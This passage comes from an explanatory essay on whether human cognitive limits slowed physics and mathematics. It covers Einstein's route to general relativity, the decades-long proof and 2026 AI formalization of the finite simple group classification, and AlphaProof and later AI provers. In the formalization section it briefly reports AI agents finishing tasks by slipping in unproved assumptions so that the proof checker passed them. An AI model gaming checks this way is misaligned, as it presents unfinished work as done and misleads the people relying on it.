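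This fits Woit's remark that the brilliance of some leading string theorists intimidated their colleagues. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields organized differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small, and particle physics, where they are enormous. Quantum gravity theorists work more like mathematicians. They don't need a laboratory, which should make it easier for an outsider to enter, but they compete for very few jobs. String theory also has many leaders, so the death of one would change little.

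The size of the effect is another reason for caution. A 9% rise in outsiders' papers is too small to suggest that a revolution had been suppressed, and the newcomers' work did not seem to overturn what came before. Earlier studies cited by Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas.

In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) estimate a much larger loss from poor allocation. They asked American professors in all major fields how much salary they would give up for more research money or fewer administrative duties, and used the answers to infer how productive the professors believed they were. In their model, redistributing the existing money and time would raise scientific output by about 160%. They treat this as a plausible upper bound, since it rests on hypothetical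 choices and on researchers' opinions of themselves. The model deals with the quantity of research, so even if the estimate is right, it can't show whether better allocation would produce a theory of quantum gravity.

### What Einstein had in 1915

General relativity is the usual example of a theory that someone reached by thought, without waiting for new data. By 1915 Einstein had four main things to work with. The first was his own special theory of relativity, from 1905, in which nothing can travel faster than light. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, so the two theories were in conflict. Einstein also knew that all bodies fall at the same rate, which Loránd Eötvös had confirmed in 1889 to about one part in 20 million. Mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann pointed him to it in 1912. Finally, there was the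 unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, which came to 43 arcseconds a century. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.)

Einstein's main idea came from the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate. A person in a closed, falling lift therefore feels no weight, and a person in an accelerating rocket can't distinguish the acceleration from gravity. Light crossing the rocket would seem to follow a curved path, so gravity must bend light too. Einstein concluded that gravity is a feature of space-time. He then spent years looking for equations that related the curvature of space-time to matter, kept the same form in any system of coordinates, and agreed with Newton's when gravity was weak.

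The finished theory turns a planet's orbit by an extra angle on each lap:

angle = 6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]

G is Newton's constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. Astronomers had already measured all of these, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. For Mercury the angle is about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, and the planet completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds per century.

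The theory also predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, which eclipse observations supported in 1919. Its prediction that clocks run more slowly where gravity is stronger passed a laboratory test in 1960. Physicists largely ignored theoretical work on black holes until observational evidence began to accumulate in the 1970s, as Duff notes in reply to Smolin's claim that correct theories triumph quickly.

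General relativity is about as close as physics comes to a case where ability was what limited progress. Other physicists had the same facts, and more staff or better instruments would not obviously have helped. Once Einstein had posed the problem, the mathematician David Hilbert reached nearly the same equations within months of hearing him lecture, and students now learn them routinely. Einstein also fits Smolin's picture of him as an outsider only in part. He was a patent clerk when he began thinking about gravity, but by 1915 he had a well-paid post in Berlin with no teaching duties.

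Data still played a larger part than the usual story suggests. The earlier version of the theory that Einstein and Grossmann published in 1913 gave only 18 arcseconds for Mercury, and this failure was one of Einstein's reasons for abandoning it. At about the same time, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a simpler theory of gravity that was mathematically consistent and in which all bodies also fell alike. But it predicted that Mercury's orbit would turn about 7 arcseconds a century in the wrong direction and that gravity would not bend light. Theorists had narrowed the field to a few theories by reasoning, and astronomical measurements then favoured one.

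Theorists working on quantum gravity have no equivalent of Mercury's 43 arcseconds, because no known observation disagrees with general relativity in a way that clearly calls for a quantum theory. They could still look for tiny effects that build up, as Mercury's did over hundreds of orbits. Smolin's 2005 essay mentioned a planned gamma-ray telescope as one way to look for them. In 2009 that telescope, by then called Fermi, detected a high-energy photon that had travelled for about 7 billion years and arrived within about a second of lower-energy photons from the same explosion. This ruled out the simplest models in which the graininess of space makes the speed of light depend on energy.

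A more capable theorist might notice something in the existing facts that everyone else has missed, as Einstein did with falling bodies. But if physicists then had two consistent theories, as in 1914, they would still need a measurement to choose between them.

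## The classification of finite simple groups and specialization

A proof settles a mathematical question for good, so mathematicians don't need measurements to choose between consistent theories. If mathematics slowed down before AI systems took part in it, a lack of experiments can't have been the cause.

### Mathematics before AI

*Mathematical Reviews*, the American Mathematical Society's index, listed about 2,000 items in 1940, its first year, and now adds more than 100,000 a year. Famous results did not become 50 times as common, so their share of the literature fell. But most of the extra papers were not attempts at famous problems. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, the economists Borjas and Doran counted the output of mathematicians based in America who published anything between 1978 and 2008. The most common number of papers was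 one, and the most common number of citations was zero.

Meanwhile, people went on solving problems that had been open for a long time.

| Problem | Posed | Solved | Solved by | What the solution built on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | About 1637 | 1994 | Andrew Wiles, with Richard Taylor | A link to elliptic curves, proved in 1986 |
| Poincaré conjecture | 1904 | 2002–03 | Grigori Perelman | Ricci flow, introduced in 1982 |
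| Bounded gaps between primes | 19th century | 2013 | Yitang Zhang | A sieve method from 2005 |
| Geometric Langlands conjecture | 1980s–90s | 2024 | Dennis Gaitsgory, Sam Raskin and seven others | Three decades of work on the same programme |

Most of the time in these waits passed before anyone had the right tools, although some of the waits do suggest extreme difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. It stood unproved for more than 350 years, but Wiles's approach became possible only in 1986, when Kenneth Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation. Wiles completed his proof eight years later. Zhang, then a little-known lecturer, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie less than 70 million apart, also eight years after the method he adapted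 was published. These intervals are only rough, because the decisive tool is easy to pick out in hindsight. Still, one person can solve a problem within a decade of getting the right tools, even if it has looked hopeless for centuries.

There is no agreed way to turn such a list into a rate of progress. Mathematicians judge the importance of a theorem partly by taste. Problems also become famous because early attempts fail, so the list leaves out important questions that people answered quickly. And the numbers are small enough to vary a lot by chance. If problems like these were solved at random, at an average rate of four every 30 years, about one 30-year period in five would still see fewer than two or more than six solved. The answer can also depend on the measure. In Wagner-Döbler's nineteenth-century figures, the number of first-rate contributors lagged behind manpower, but the number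 of theorems did not. It is therefore unclear whether pure mathematics slowed at all before AI. The history of the classification of finite simple groups, a very large proof, gives better evidence about what held mathematicians back.

### What the theorem says

A group is a collection of transformations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single transformation in the collection, and every transformation can be undone. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the example of the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same.

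Mathematicians can often split a group into smaller ones. Each rotation of the cube rearranges the three lines that join the centres of opposite faces. Four of the rotations (three half-turns and doing nothing) leave all three lines in place, and these four form a group of their own. The six possible rearrangements of the lines form another. Both split again, leaving groups of 2, 2, 2 and 3 elements that can't be split further. Such groups are called simple, and they play a role similar to that of primes in arithmetic. The comparison isn't exact, because different groups can have the same simple parts, as the 24 rotations of the cube and the 24 rotations of a regular 24-sided polygon do. The smallest simple group whose number of elements isn't prime is the group of 60 rotations of a regular dodecahedron.

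The classification theorem lists every finite simple group. The list includes the cyclic groups with a prime number of elements, the alternating groups on five or more symbols, and 16 infinite families "of Lie type", which come from algebra over finite number systems. The other 26 groups, called sporadic, belong to none of these families. The largest of them, the Monster, has about 8 × 10^53 elements. Most of the difficulty is in proving that the list is complete.

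### How a hundred mathematicians proved it

Otto Hölder asked for a list of the finite simple groups in 1892. In 1954 Richard Brauer told an international congress that the theory of finite groups had been "rather in a state of stagnation in recent years". The next 30 years were the most productive in the subject's history, so anyone who had taken the stagnation as a sign of a ceiling would have been wrong.

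Brauer's method was to find an involution, an element that cancels itself when applied twice, and study its centralizer, the set of elements that commute with it. Brauer and Fowler proved that only finitely many simple groups can share a given centralizer, as Remmert and Waldecker explain in *Big mathematics*, a history of the classification. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in 255 pages, that every finite simple group outside the cyclic family has an even number of elements. Any such group contains an involution, so Brauer's method could be tried on all of them. Two years later, Zvonimir Janko started from one possible centralizer and discovered a sporadic group with 175,560 elements, the first found in almost a century.

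By 1972 mathematicians had enough partial results for Daniel Gorenstein to propose a plan for the whole proof. It starts by assuming that the list of simple groups is incomplete and taking the smallest missing group. Any smaller simple group inside it must be on the list, so mathematicians know a great deal about its parts. They then divide the possibilities into cases, each of which must end in a contradiction or reveal a new group. Colleagues thought the plan was good but completely unrealistic. Four years later, one of them, Jon Alperin, wrote in a letter "that the ball game is over".

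The finished proof took up 10,000 to 15,000 pages, in about 500 articles by more than 100 authors. It is probably the longest proof people have ever written.

Money was not much of a constraint. Alperin guessed that the whole effort had cost a few million dollars, which he called "peanuts" compared with other sciences. Computing was sometimes scarce, but mathematicians could work around the shortage. In 1978 Charles Sims estimated that constructing the Monster would occupy a major computer centre for most of a year, but in 1980 Robert Griess constructed it without a computer.

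Organization probably mattered more than ability. Conferences let people hear about results long before publication, and Gorenstein's plan let newcomers work on one case without mastering the rest. Remmert and Waldecker think that other people would have found many of the individual results within a few years, but that the proof might have taken decades longer without a coordinator. They also say that losing certain key ideas would have changed the project dramatically, so ability still mattered. But the rapid progress after 1972 suggests that the field had mainly lacked a way to divide up the labour.

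The proof still had a large gap when Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete. The missing case concerned "quasithin" groups, for which a number describing how the prime 2 interacts with the other primes dividing the group's size equals 2. Someone had treated part of this case but never published the work. Mathematicians relied on the theorem for about two decades before Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a 1,221-page proof.

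### The race to shorten the proof

*Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) recounts how Gorenstein and Richard Lyons began to rewrite the proof in the 1980s, and how Ronald Solomon later joined them. The mathematicians who wrote the original proof had worked without knowing the full list of groups, and had sometimes duplicated one another's work. A new version could start from the list and follow a single plan. According to a discussion on Lean Zulip (2024), a forum for users of the proof checker, this version was nearly complete at about 5,000 pages. Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon had also written a 350-page overview, which Scientific American (2015) compares to study notes.

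The rewriters were in a hurry because the people who understood the proof were getting old. Gorenstein died in 1992, Janko in 2022 and Alperin in 2025. Bernd Fischer and John Conway, who had discovered several of the sporadic groups, both died in 2020. Young mathematicians have little reason to spend years learning to prove a theorem that they can cite. A field could therefore lose its understanding of a proof even if people were still capable of understanding it. Training a few dozen students would fix this, although from the outside it would look like a comprehension ceiling.

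### The computer-checked version

A participant in the Lean discussion thought it hopeless to ask people to formalize such a long proof, meaning to rewrite it as code that Lean can check. But they expected AI to manage it soon, because the arguments need less advanced machinery than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, fifteen people had spent six years formalizing Feit and Thompson's theorem, and at that pace, 15,000 pages would have taken them about 350 years. Between January and August 2026, a team based mainly at Tsinghua University used AI to formalize that theorem and three others from the classification.

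On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked version of the whole proof. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the result was about 43.1 million lines of code. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, lists 31 human contributors. The team also used existing libraries, including about 1.2 million lines from what seems to be a Tsinghua project.

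机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the work. On 1 October the team drew up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. From the next day, agents claimed tasks, searched the literature, wrote proofs and reviewed one another's work, while mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles. At first, agents often finished a task by adding an unproved assumption. Lean accepted the code because the conclusion followed from the assumption, and the team had to delete tens of thousands of lines. On 13 October progress nearly stopped. The agents were still writing proofs but could not judge how much of each large problem remained. The staff divided the work into smaller tasks and required the agents to explain how the pieces would fit together. Gorenstein's plan had solved much the same problem for human mathematicians.

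Writing out every step exposed many mistakes in the published papers. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy ones, or about one for every 440 pages. In one lemma from the quasithin proof, two quantities were supposed to be equal, but an agent found a group for which one is 1 and the other is 2. The lemma holds with an inequality instead, though the team had to repair some of the later reasoning.

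The most serious mistake was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The theorem classifies unbalanced groups, which Cook (2026) defines in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Every finite group G has a largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements, written O(G). (A normal subgroup is one that can be used to split the group.) G is unbalanced if, for some involution t with centralizer C(t), O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G). Walter assumed that a certain operation on members of one family of simple groups would always produce a member of that family. The agents found that the operation can turn PSL₂(49), a group of 2 × 2 matrices over a number system with 49 elements, into PSL₂(7), which is not in the family.

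The theorem is still true, but the team needed another way to prove it. They consulted Lyons and Solomon, and an idea Solomon had published in 1976 was crucial to the new proof. The agents then formulated and proved a new result to complete the argument. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter argument that didn't need this result, so completing the proof was not beyond human ability.

The coded statement of the theorem could still be wrong, and in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how easily this can happen. A natural two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are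 correct is that the proof works. This is good evidence that no group is missing, since an incomplete list would make the theorem false, but weaker evidence that no definition is too broad, since the theorem could still be proved with extra groups on the list.

### A proof nobody could hold in their head

People can understand the classification in pieces. Specialists followed each paper, and when one paper failed, Lyons and Solomon knew the subject well enough to help repair it. If understanding a proof means being able to follow it, say why it works and apply it elsewhere, the community seems to have understood most of this one. But Remmert and Waldecker call it "difficult or impossible to understand as a whole", and nobody noticed Walter's mistake for 40 years. A group that divides up a proof can miss errors that fall between its members' specialties.

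The computer-checked version removes most of the doubt about whether the theorem is true, but not the difficulty of understanding it. At ten seconds a line, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need about 60 years just to read the code. A shorter proof would help more with understanding, and writing one still takes people (or AI systems) who know which parts matter.

The classification is mostly evidence against a cognitive ceiling. No individual could hold the whole proof in mind, yet people discovered it without AI through several decades of organized labour. The formalization was also mainly a matter of labour. It was impractical for people because of its length, and the agents worked from a proof that already existed.

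### The burden of knowledge

Dividing a proof among specialists is what Benjamin Jones's theory would predict. In his 2009 paper on "the death of the renaissance man", people respond to a growing burden of knowledge by studying for longer or by learning a narrower area. In simplified form,

number of topics a person masters = years of study / years needed per topic

Suppose a problem draws on six topics. If each takes two years to learn and people study for six years, each person masters three topics and two people can cover the problem. If each topic later takes four years and people study for eight, each person masters only two, and covering the problem takes three people. Researchers then start later, know a smaller part of their subject and work in larger teams, even though they are as able as before. Each also contributes less, which lowers research productivity.

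Jones found all three trends among American inventors. Their age at first patent rose over time, they became more specialized, and their teams grew. Fields with more to learn also had more specialized inventors and larger teams, though the age at first patent hardly differed between fields. In the model, the ages are similar because people who enter a field with more to learn specialize more instead of studying longer.

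Mathematics is a useful test because it doesn't need laboratories, which are another reason teams grow. In 2007 Jones and two colleagues reported that the share of mathematics papers with more than one author had risen from 19% to 57% in about 45 years. *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics* (Brendel and Schweitzer, 2019) covers 48,851 mathematicians who published in ten leading journals over 64 years. Their average age when they first published in one of these journals rose significantly, as did the number of references in single-author papers and the number of co-authors.

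The theory predicts these trends, but each has another possible cause. Many more mathematicians now compete for space in the same ten journals, which could delay a first paper even if nobody needed longer to learn the subject. Reference lists have grown in nearly every field, and email has made it easier to work with people elsewhere. The evidence is suggestive, but would be stronger if the trends were largest in the areas with the most to learn.

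The main objection is that better theories compress what people have to learn. A student doesn't repeat every mistake and detour that led to a result, and most users of the classification need only the list of groups. Even the proof has shrunk to about a third of its original length, though that took some of the few people qualified to do it around 40 years. Compression can slow the growth of the burden, or even reverse it, as quantum mechanics once did in physics. But people have to do that work, and a new proof of an old theorem brings less credit than a new theorem.

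A burden of knowledge does come from human limits, since people learn slowly and don't live very long. A team can get round these limits when a problem divides into parts, as the classification did. It's less clear that a team can help when the solution depends on noticing a connection between two subjects and nobody knows both. A field could then get stuck even though each half of the answer was familiar to someone.

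### Soviet mathematicians in America

When the Soviet Union ended, American mathematics suddenly gained a group of very able researchers. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from the West and had different specialities. In the late 1980s they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one. After 1990 more than 1,000 of them emigrated, and 336 settled in the United States. Between 1992 and 2008, these 336 published an average of 20 more papers each than the average American mathematician.

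Some Americans benefited at once. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician then at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the country who might know how to solve it. The methods he needed were already known in the Soviet Union, and he expected to solve the problem with a Soviet visitor who knew them.

Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American mathematician's earlier work matched Soviet specialities, and compared how output changed after 1992. An American whose fields overlapped completely with the Soviets' published about 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose fields were unrelated. Over 17 years, the difference comes to 2.2 papers, a third of the 6.8 that the average American published. The quarter of Americans with the most overlap also produced about 20% fewer papers in the most-cited tenth.

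Total output barely changed. Borjas and Doran used the Americans' earlier records to predict that the Americans would publish 9,482 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. The Americans published 8,875, and the emigrants added 371, for a total of 9,245. The difference from the prediction is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Adding researchers would also have little effect at a discovery ceiling, so these totals alone can't rule one out. But a shortage of jobs explains the details better. The number of full-time faculty with doctorates in departments that trained PhD students rose only from 6,008 to 6,147 in the first half of the 1990s, and it fell at the leading departments. Harvard asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians find a place in American mathematics, and all of them refused. Many of the Americans who faced the most competition moved to lower-ranked institutions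 or stopped publishing. If their fields had run out of solvable problems, the emigrants would have struggled in those fields too.

The result is less certain over a longer period. For 1992 to 2008, Borjas and Doran estimate a gain of 284 papers a year, with a standard error of about 167, while the emigrants published 432. These figures are compatible with no overall gain, but also with almost all of the emigrants' papers being additional. Jobs were probably scarce in the 1990s, but the study doesn't show that extra mathematicians can never increase the total. A count of papers could also miss an important theorem that replaced a forgettable one.

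### Olympiad contestants

The supply of ability may not be fixed either. Agarwal and Gaule's *Invisible Geniuses* (2020) followed the careers of thousands of teenage contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad from 1981 to 2000, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Misallocation of International Math Talent* (2018). With each extra point scored, a contestant was more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics and to become heavily cited. The American Economic Association's *Hidden genius* (2020) reports that high scorers were also more likely to win the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

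These contestants were all among the best young mathematicians in their countries, so differences in ability seem to matter even near the top. That would be surprising if every remaining problem were either easy enough for any professional to solve or too hard for everyone. Ability doesn't explain the whole link, because a high score may also reflect coaching or ambition, and a medal can help its winner get into a better university. Olympiad problems also have known solutions that contestants can find within hours, whereas research can take years and may lead nowhere.

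Contestants from poorer countries contributed less to mathematics than contestants from richer countries with the same scores. Some of them may have chosen well-paid work in other fields, which is a loss to mathematics but not necessarily to them or to society. If students in poorer countries had less coaching, an equal score would suggest greater ability, and the loss to mathematics would be larger than the comparison implies.

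Agarwal and Gaule's results therefore suggest that ability was scarce among working mathematicians partly because some very able people never became mathematicians. This makes it harder to treat slow progress as evidence of a human limit, since the profession has never had all of the most able people working on its problems. Their absence could also worsen the effect of falling average ability, if a growing profession takes in weaker candidates at home while stronger ones abroad go into other work. But if research posts remain as scarce as they were in the 1990s, bringing these people into mathematics would partly displace others. The gain would then be only the difference between what the newcomers and the people they replaced could have done.

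## AlphaProof and learning from a proof checker

The International Mathematical Olympiad, which Agarwal and Gaule used to study human talent, has also become a standard test of AI. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together performed at silver-medal level. One of them, AlphaProof, writes proofs in Lean and learns from whether Lean accepts them. Newer systems have overtaken it, but it still shows how an AI system can improve at mathematics without many human proofs to copy.

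People have written far less mathematics in Lean than in ordinary language. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) counts about 255,000 proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) says that models that work in ordinary language have orders of magnitude more text to learn from, but can produce plausible steps that are wrong.

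### How AlphaProof learns

DeepMind first needed many more problems in Lean, so it used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems, from school exercises to Olympiad questions. This produced about 80 million formal statements, according to Chen and Jiang's *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). The translations didn't have to be accurate. If Gemini left out the condition that a number must be positive, the new statement might be false, but AlphaProof could still practise by disproving it.

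These statements came without proofs, so AlphaProof had to find them. At each point in a proof, Lean lists the remaining goals and the facts the prover may use. To show that every whole number is even or odd, for example, a prover might start with a step, which Lean users call a tactic, that picks an arbitrary number n and leaves the goal of showing that n is even or odd. AlphaProof's neural network had already trained on a large body of text and code, then on human proofs from Mathlib. Given a list of goals, it proposes tactics with a probability for each and estimates how many steps are left.

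A search then tries sequences of tactics, since the first suggestion often leads nowhere. It chooses between them with a formula similar to the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess and Go. In simplified form,

priority = average result so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the probability the network gave the tactic, N is how often the search has visited this point in the proof, n is how often it has tried this tactic there, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1, N is 100 and results range from 0 to 1. A tactic with a probability of 0.6 that has averaged 0.5 over 80 tries gets a priority of about 0.57. One with a probability of 0.2 that has averaged 0.4 over 4 tries gets a priority of 0.8, so the search tries it next. This stops the search from spending all its time on the tactic the network rated most probable.

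Some tactics split a goal into several, all of which must be proved. AlphaProof works first on the one that looks hardest. It scores a proof by its longest branch, which rewards breaking a problem into parts. If a tactic creates two goals that take three and five more steps, the score is −6 (one step plus five) rather than −9 (one plus three plus five).

When Lean accepts a complete proof or disproof, its steps become training data, and the network becomes more likely to propose similar steps. The system can then solve problems it couldn't solve before, and their proofs provide more training data. It concentrates on problems it has not solved or solves only sometimes, because it has little left to learn from those it always solves.

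This loop can stall on a very hard problem, because a search that never succeeds produces nothing to learn from. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) described theorem proving as harder than chess or Go in this respect, because a prover had no obvious way to generate easier problems to tackle first. AlphaProof uses a language model to write variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalizations and versions with a condition removed. It then trains on the variants and the target together, sometimes for days.

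DeepMind largely made up for a shortage of human examples by using a great deal of computing. Kripner and Straka put the amount at about 100,000 TPU-days for translation and 80,000 for training, where a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. Practising on variants took about 500 more TPU-days for each problem.

### Learning and search

Experiments on similar systems suggest that AlphaProof benefits from learning as well as from searching faster than people can. Faster search alone would add labour but not ability. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, a system that alternated between searching for proofs and learning from those it found did much better than one that spent the same amount of computation on search alone. Given a collection of problems with a wide enough range of difficulty, it solved increasingly hard ones without human proofs of them.

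Training might still have only made the system more reliable at finding proofs it would have found eventually. If so, the trained version's advantage over the untrained one should shrink as both get more attempts. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) tested this by comparing a model before and after it learned from Lean's checks of its proofs. The trained model solved more problems at every number of attempts tested, which suggests a gain in ability, though the untrained one might have caught up with far more attempts. Earlier work in ordinary language had mostly found a gain in reliability. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that a newer system kept improving as this kind of training continued.

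Human proofs matter most at the start. Kripner and Straka built a small prover from scratch and trained it on human mathematics first, because even producing valid and varied tactics is difficult. It eventually solved 50.8% of a standard set of Olympiad and undergraduate problems, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. Improving the search also helped, but forcing the prover to try more varied tactics added only 2 percentage points.

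### From a silver medal to perfect scores

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. Its companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The comparison with human contestants favored the systems, because people translated the problems into Lean by hand and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants had nine hours for all six.

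A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 with general models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies got full marks in July 2026. One was RedNote, a social media company, whose model was the lightest of three versions, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). The other was Huawei. 钟's *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (2026) explains that Huawei entered a specialized contest system that could call on tools for algebra and geometry.

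Progress on the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, was just as fast. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports that its predecessor proved 331 of 660 past problems in Lean. *Eureka*, published in November 2026, reports that a freely available language model with no special training for the task proved 670 of 672. A prover no longer seems to need its own training programme on the scale of AlphaProof's.

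Contest problems show how quickly the systems improved, but they can't reveal a human ceiling, because people wrote them and already knew the answers. Testing for a ceiling requires problems that nobody has solved.

### General models with a proof checker

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., May 2026) applies a newer Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, to open problems. In the system's basic version, a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a proof in Lean. Lean returns any errors, and the model revises the proof. If a session ends with gaps in the proof, the model adds notes on what it has learned, and the next session starts from there.

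The full version can also send small gaps to AlphaProof, and it keeps a shared pool of partial proofs to build on. Lean can't rank these by how promising they are because it checks only whether a proof is complete, so a cheaper language model compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version on 353 problems from a catalogue of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators left open. It solved nine, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. That figure excludes the 344 failures, and the search for tractable problems was also expensive. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years.

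Two of the nine Erdős problems came from a 1970 question about infinite sets of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger ones. Erdős wanted to know how dense such a set could be. The system built its sets from widely spaced blocks of numbers, using the centuries-old Chinese remainder theorem and sets that contain no three evenly spaced numbers. People could probably have found the answer with more effort, since these ideas were familiar, but the question had stayed open for 56 years even though several mathematicians had published work on it.

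Tsoukalas and colleagues then tested simpler systems on the nine problems. The basic version solved all of them. In a detailed comparison on six of them, the full version was two to five times cheaper on two problems but roughly twice as expensive on the other four. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic version with smaller language models solved any of the nine, so a proof checker wasn't enough without a model that could propose good ideas. The test can't show which version is better overall, because the full version had already solved all nine problems and nobody ran the basic version on the other 344.

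In August, *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave newer general models the same 492 OEIS conjectures, a simple set of tools and a budget of up to $50 per conjecture.

| System | Conjectures resolved | Average cost of a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus (full version) | 9% | About $10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | $9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | $6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | $10 |

The models improved at the same time as the tools became simpler, but the improvement probably came more from the models, because a more elaborate set of tools made no difference in Adamczewski's tests. These costs exclude failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 345 conjectures, and if each failure used its full $50, the total cost was more than $120 for each of the 147 it resolved.

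On a random sample of 100 conjectures, with a limit of $200 each, the best model resolved 44%. The success rate rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, so if the trend continued, $2,000 per conjecture would bring it to about 54%. This looks like depletion, since each further success costs more but there is no sign of a hard limit.

However, these results are weak evidence for or against a human ceiling. Most of the conjectures were probably still open because few people had tried to solve them. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for nearly half, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no outside references.

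### What a proof checker can't provide

In mathematics, a proof checker lets a system use computing power to get reliable feedback. The system can attempt a problem thousands of times, keep an attempt that works and learn from it, even if nobody has ever written down a solution. Checking also takes little time. In *Eureka*, the proof checker Lean took up only 9% of the running time, while the language model took up 86%. A shortage of human examples therefore need not stop progress in mathematics, but theoretical physics has no comparable checker for whether a theory describes nature.

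The models still depend on a large human literature. AlphaProof learned from human text and human proofs before it learned from its own proofs, and its million original problems came from people. Google DeepMind says AlphaProof would have been impossible without the contributors to Lean and Mathlib. A companion system had to handle geometry because Mathlib covered too little of the subject. AlphaProof Nexus likewise did best in areas where Mathlib is well developed.

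Human mathematicians also depend on earlier work, so the systems' dependence on it doesn't make their results less original. The literature would limit the systems only if progress stopped once they had absorbed it, and the training experiments suggest that progress continues. Adamczewski also found that giving models access to 476,000 mathematics papers didn't help them solve more conjectures. However, the models had probably learned much of that material in training, which weakens this evidence.

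A more serious limitation is that Lean can't identify a problem worth solving. Chen and Jiang argue that nobody can write a formula that rewards originality, partly because a program would have to compare each proof with all existing ones and judge whether the difference mattered. A system rewarded only for correctness may tend to produce safe, long-winded arguments.

The risk Buzzard described, that statements are coded wrongly, has occurred here too. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an audit that found systematic differences between the original problems in a widely used benchmark and their Lean versions. AlphaProof Nexus solved two Erdős problems under the wrong definition of "density", then solved them again after people corrected the definition.

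Machines can pose mathematical problems, though. In 1996 a program called Graffiti proposed a conjecture about networks, and AlphaProof Nexus proved it 30 years later. But people decided that conjecture was worth trying. If machines lack taste in choosing problems, that would matter more for the future direction of mathematics than for testing a discovery ceiling, because people have already stated the famous open problems.

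The success of general models also shows that a formal checker isn't essential. Aarhus University, where one of the developers of AlphaProof Nexus works, notes that the strongest formal and informal systems all use general language models. Chen and Jiang describe an informal system called Aletheia, which drafts a proof in ordinary language, looks for errors, revises it and searches the web for relevant papers. It has produced entire mathematical papers.

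These models also learn from feedback, because their training rewards correct answers. A simple program can provide that feedback without Lean when a problem has a known numerical answer. A new proof in ordinary language is harder to check, and an expert may need days to find a subtle mistake. Kripner and Straka expect human checking to become the bottleneck as AI produces more proofs. Lean removes much of that work, so its main advantage may now be saving experts' time rather than training models.

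## From Erdős problems to the Unique Games Conjecture

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems solved open problems ranging from some that almost nobody had worked on to some that had occupied research communities for decades. A problem can stay open because people are unable to solve it or because too few have tried, and the reason differs among these problems.

### Problems few people had tried

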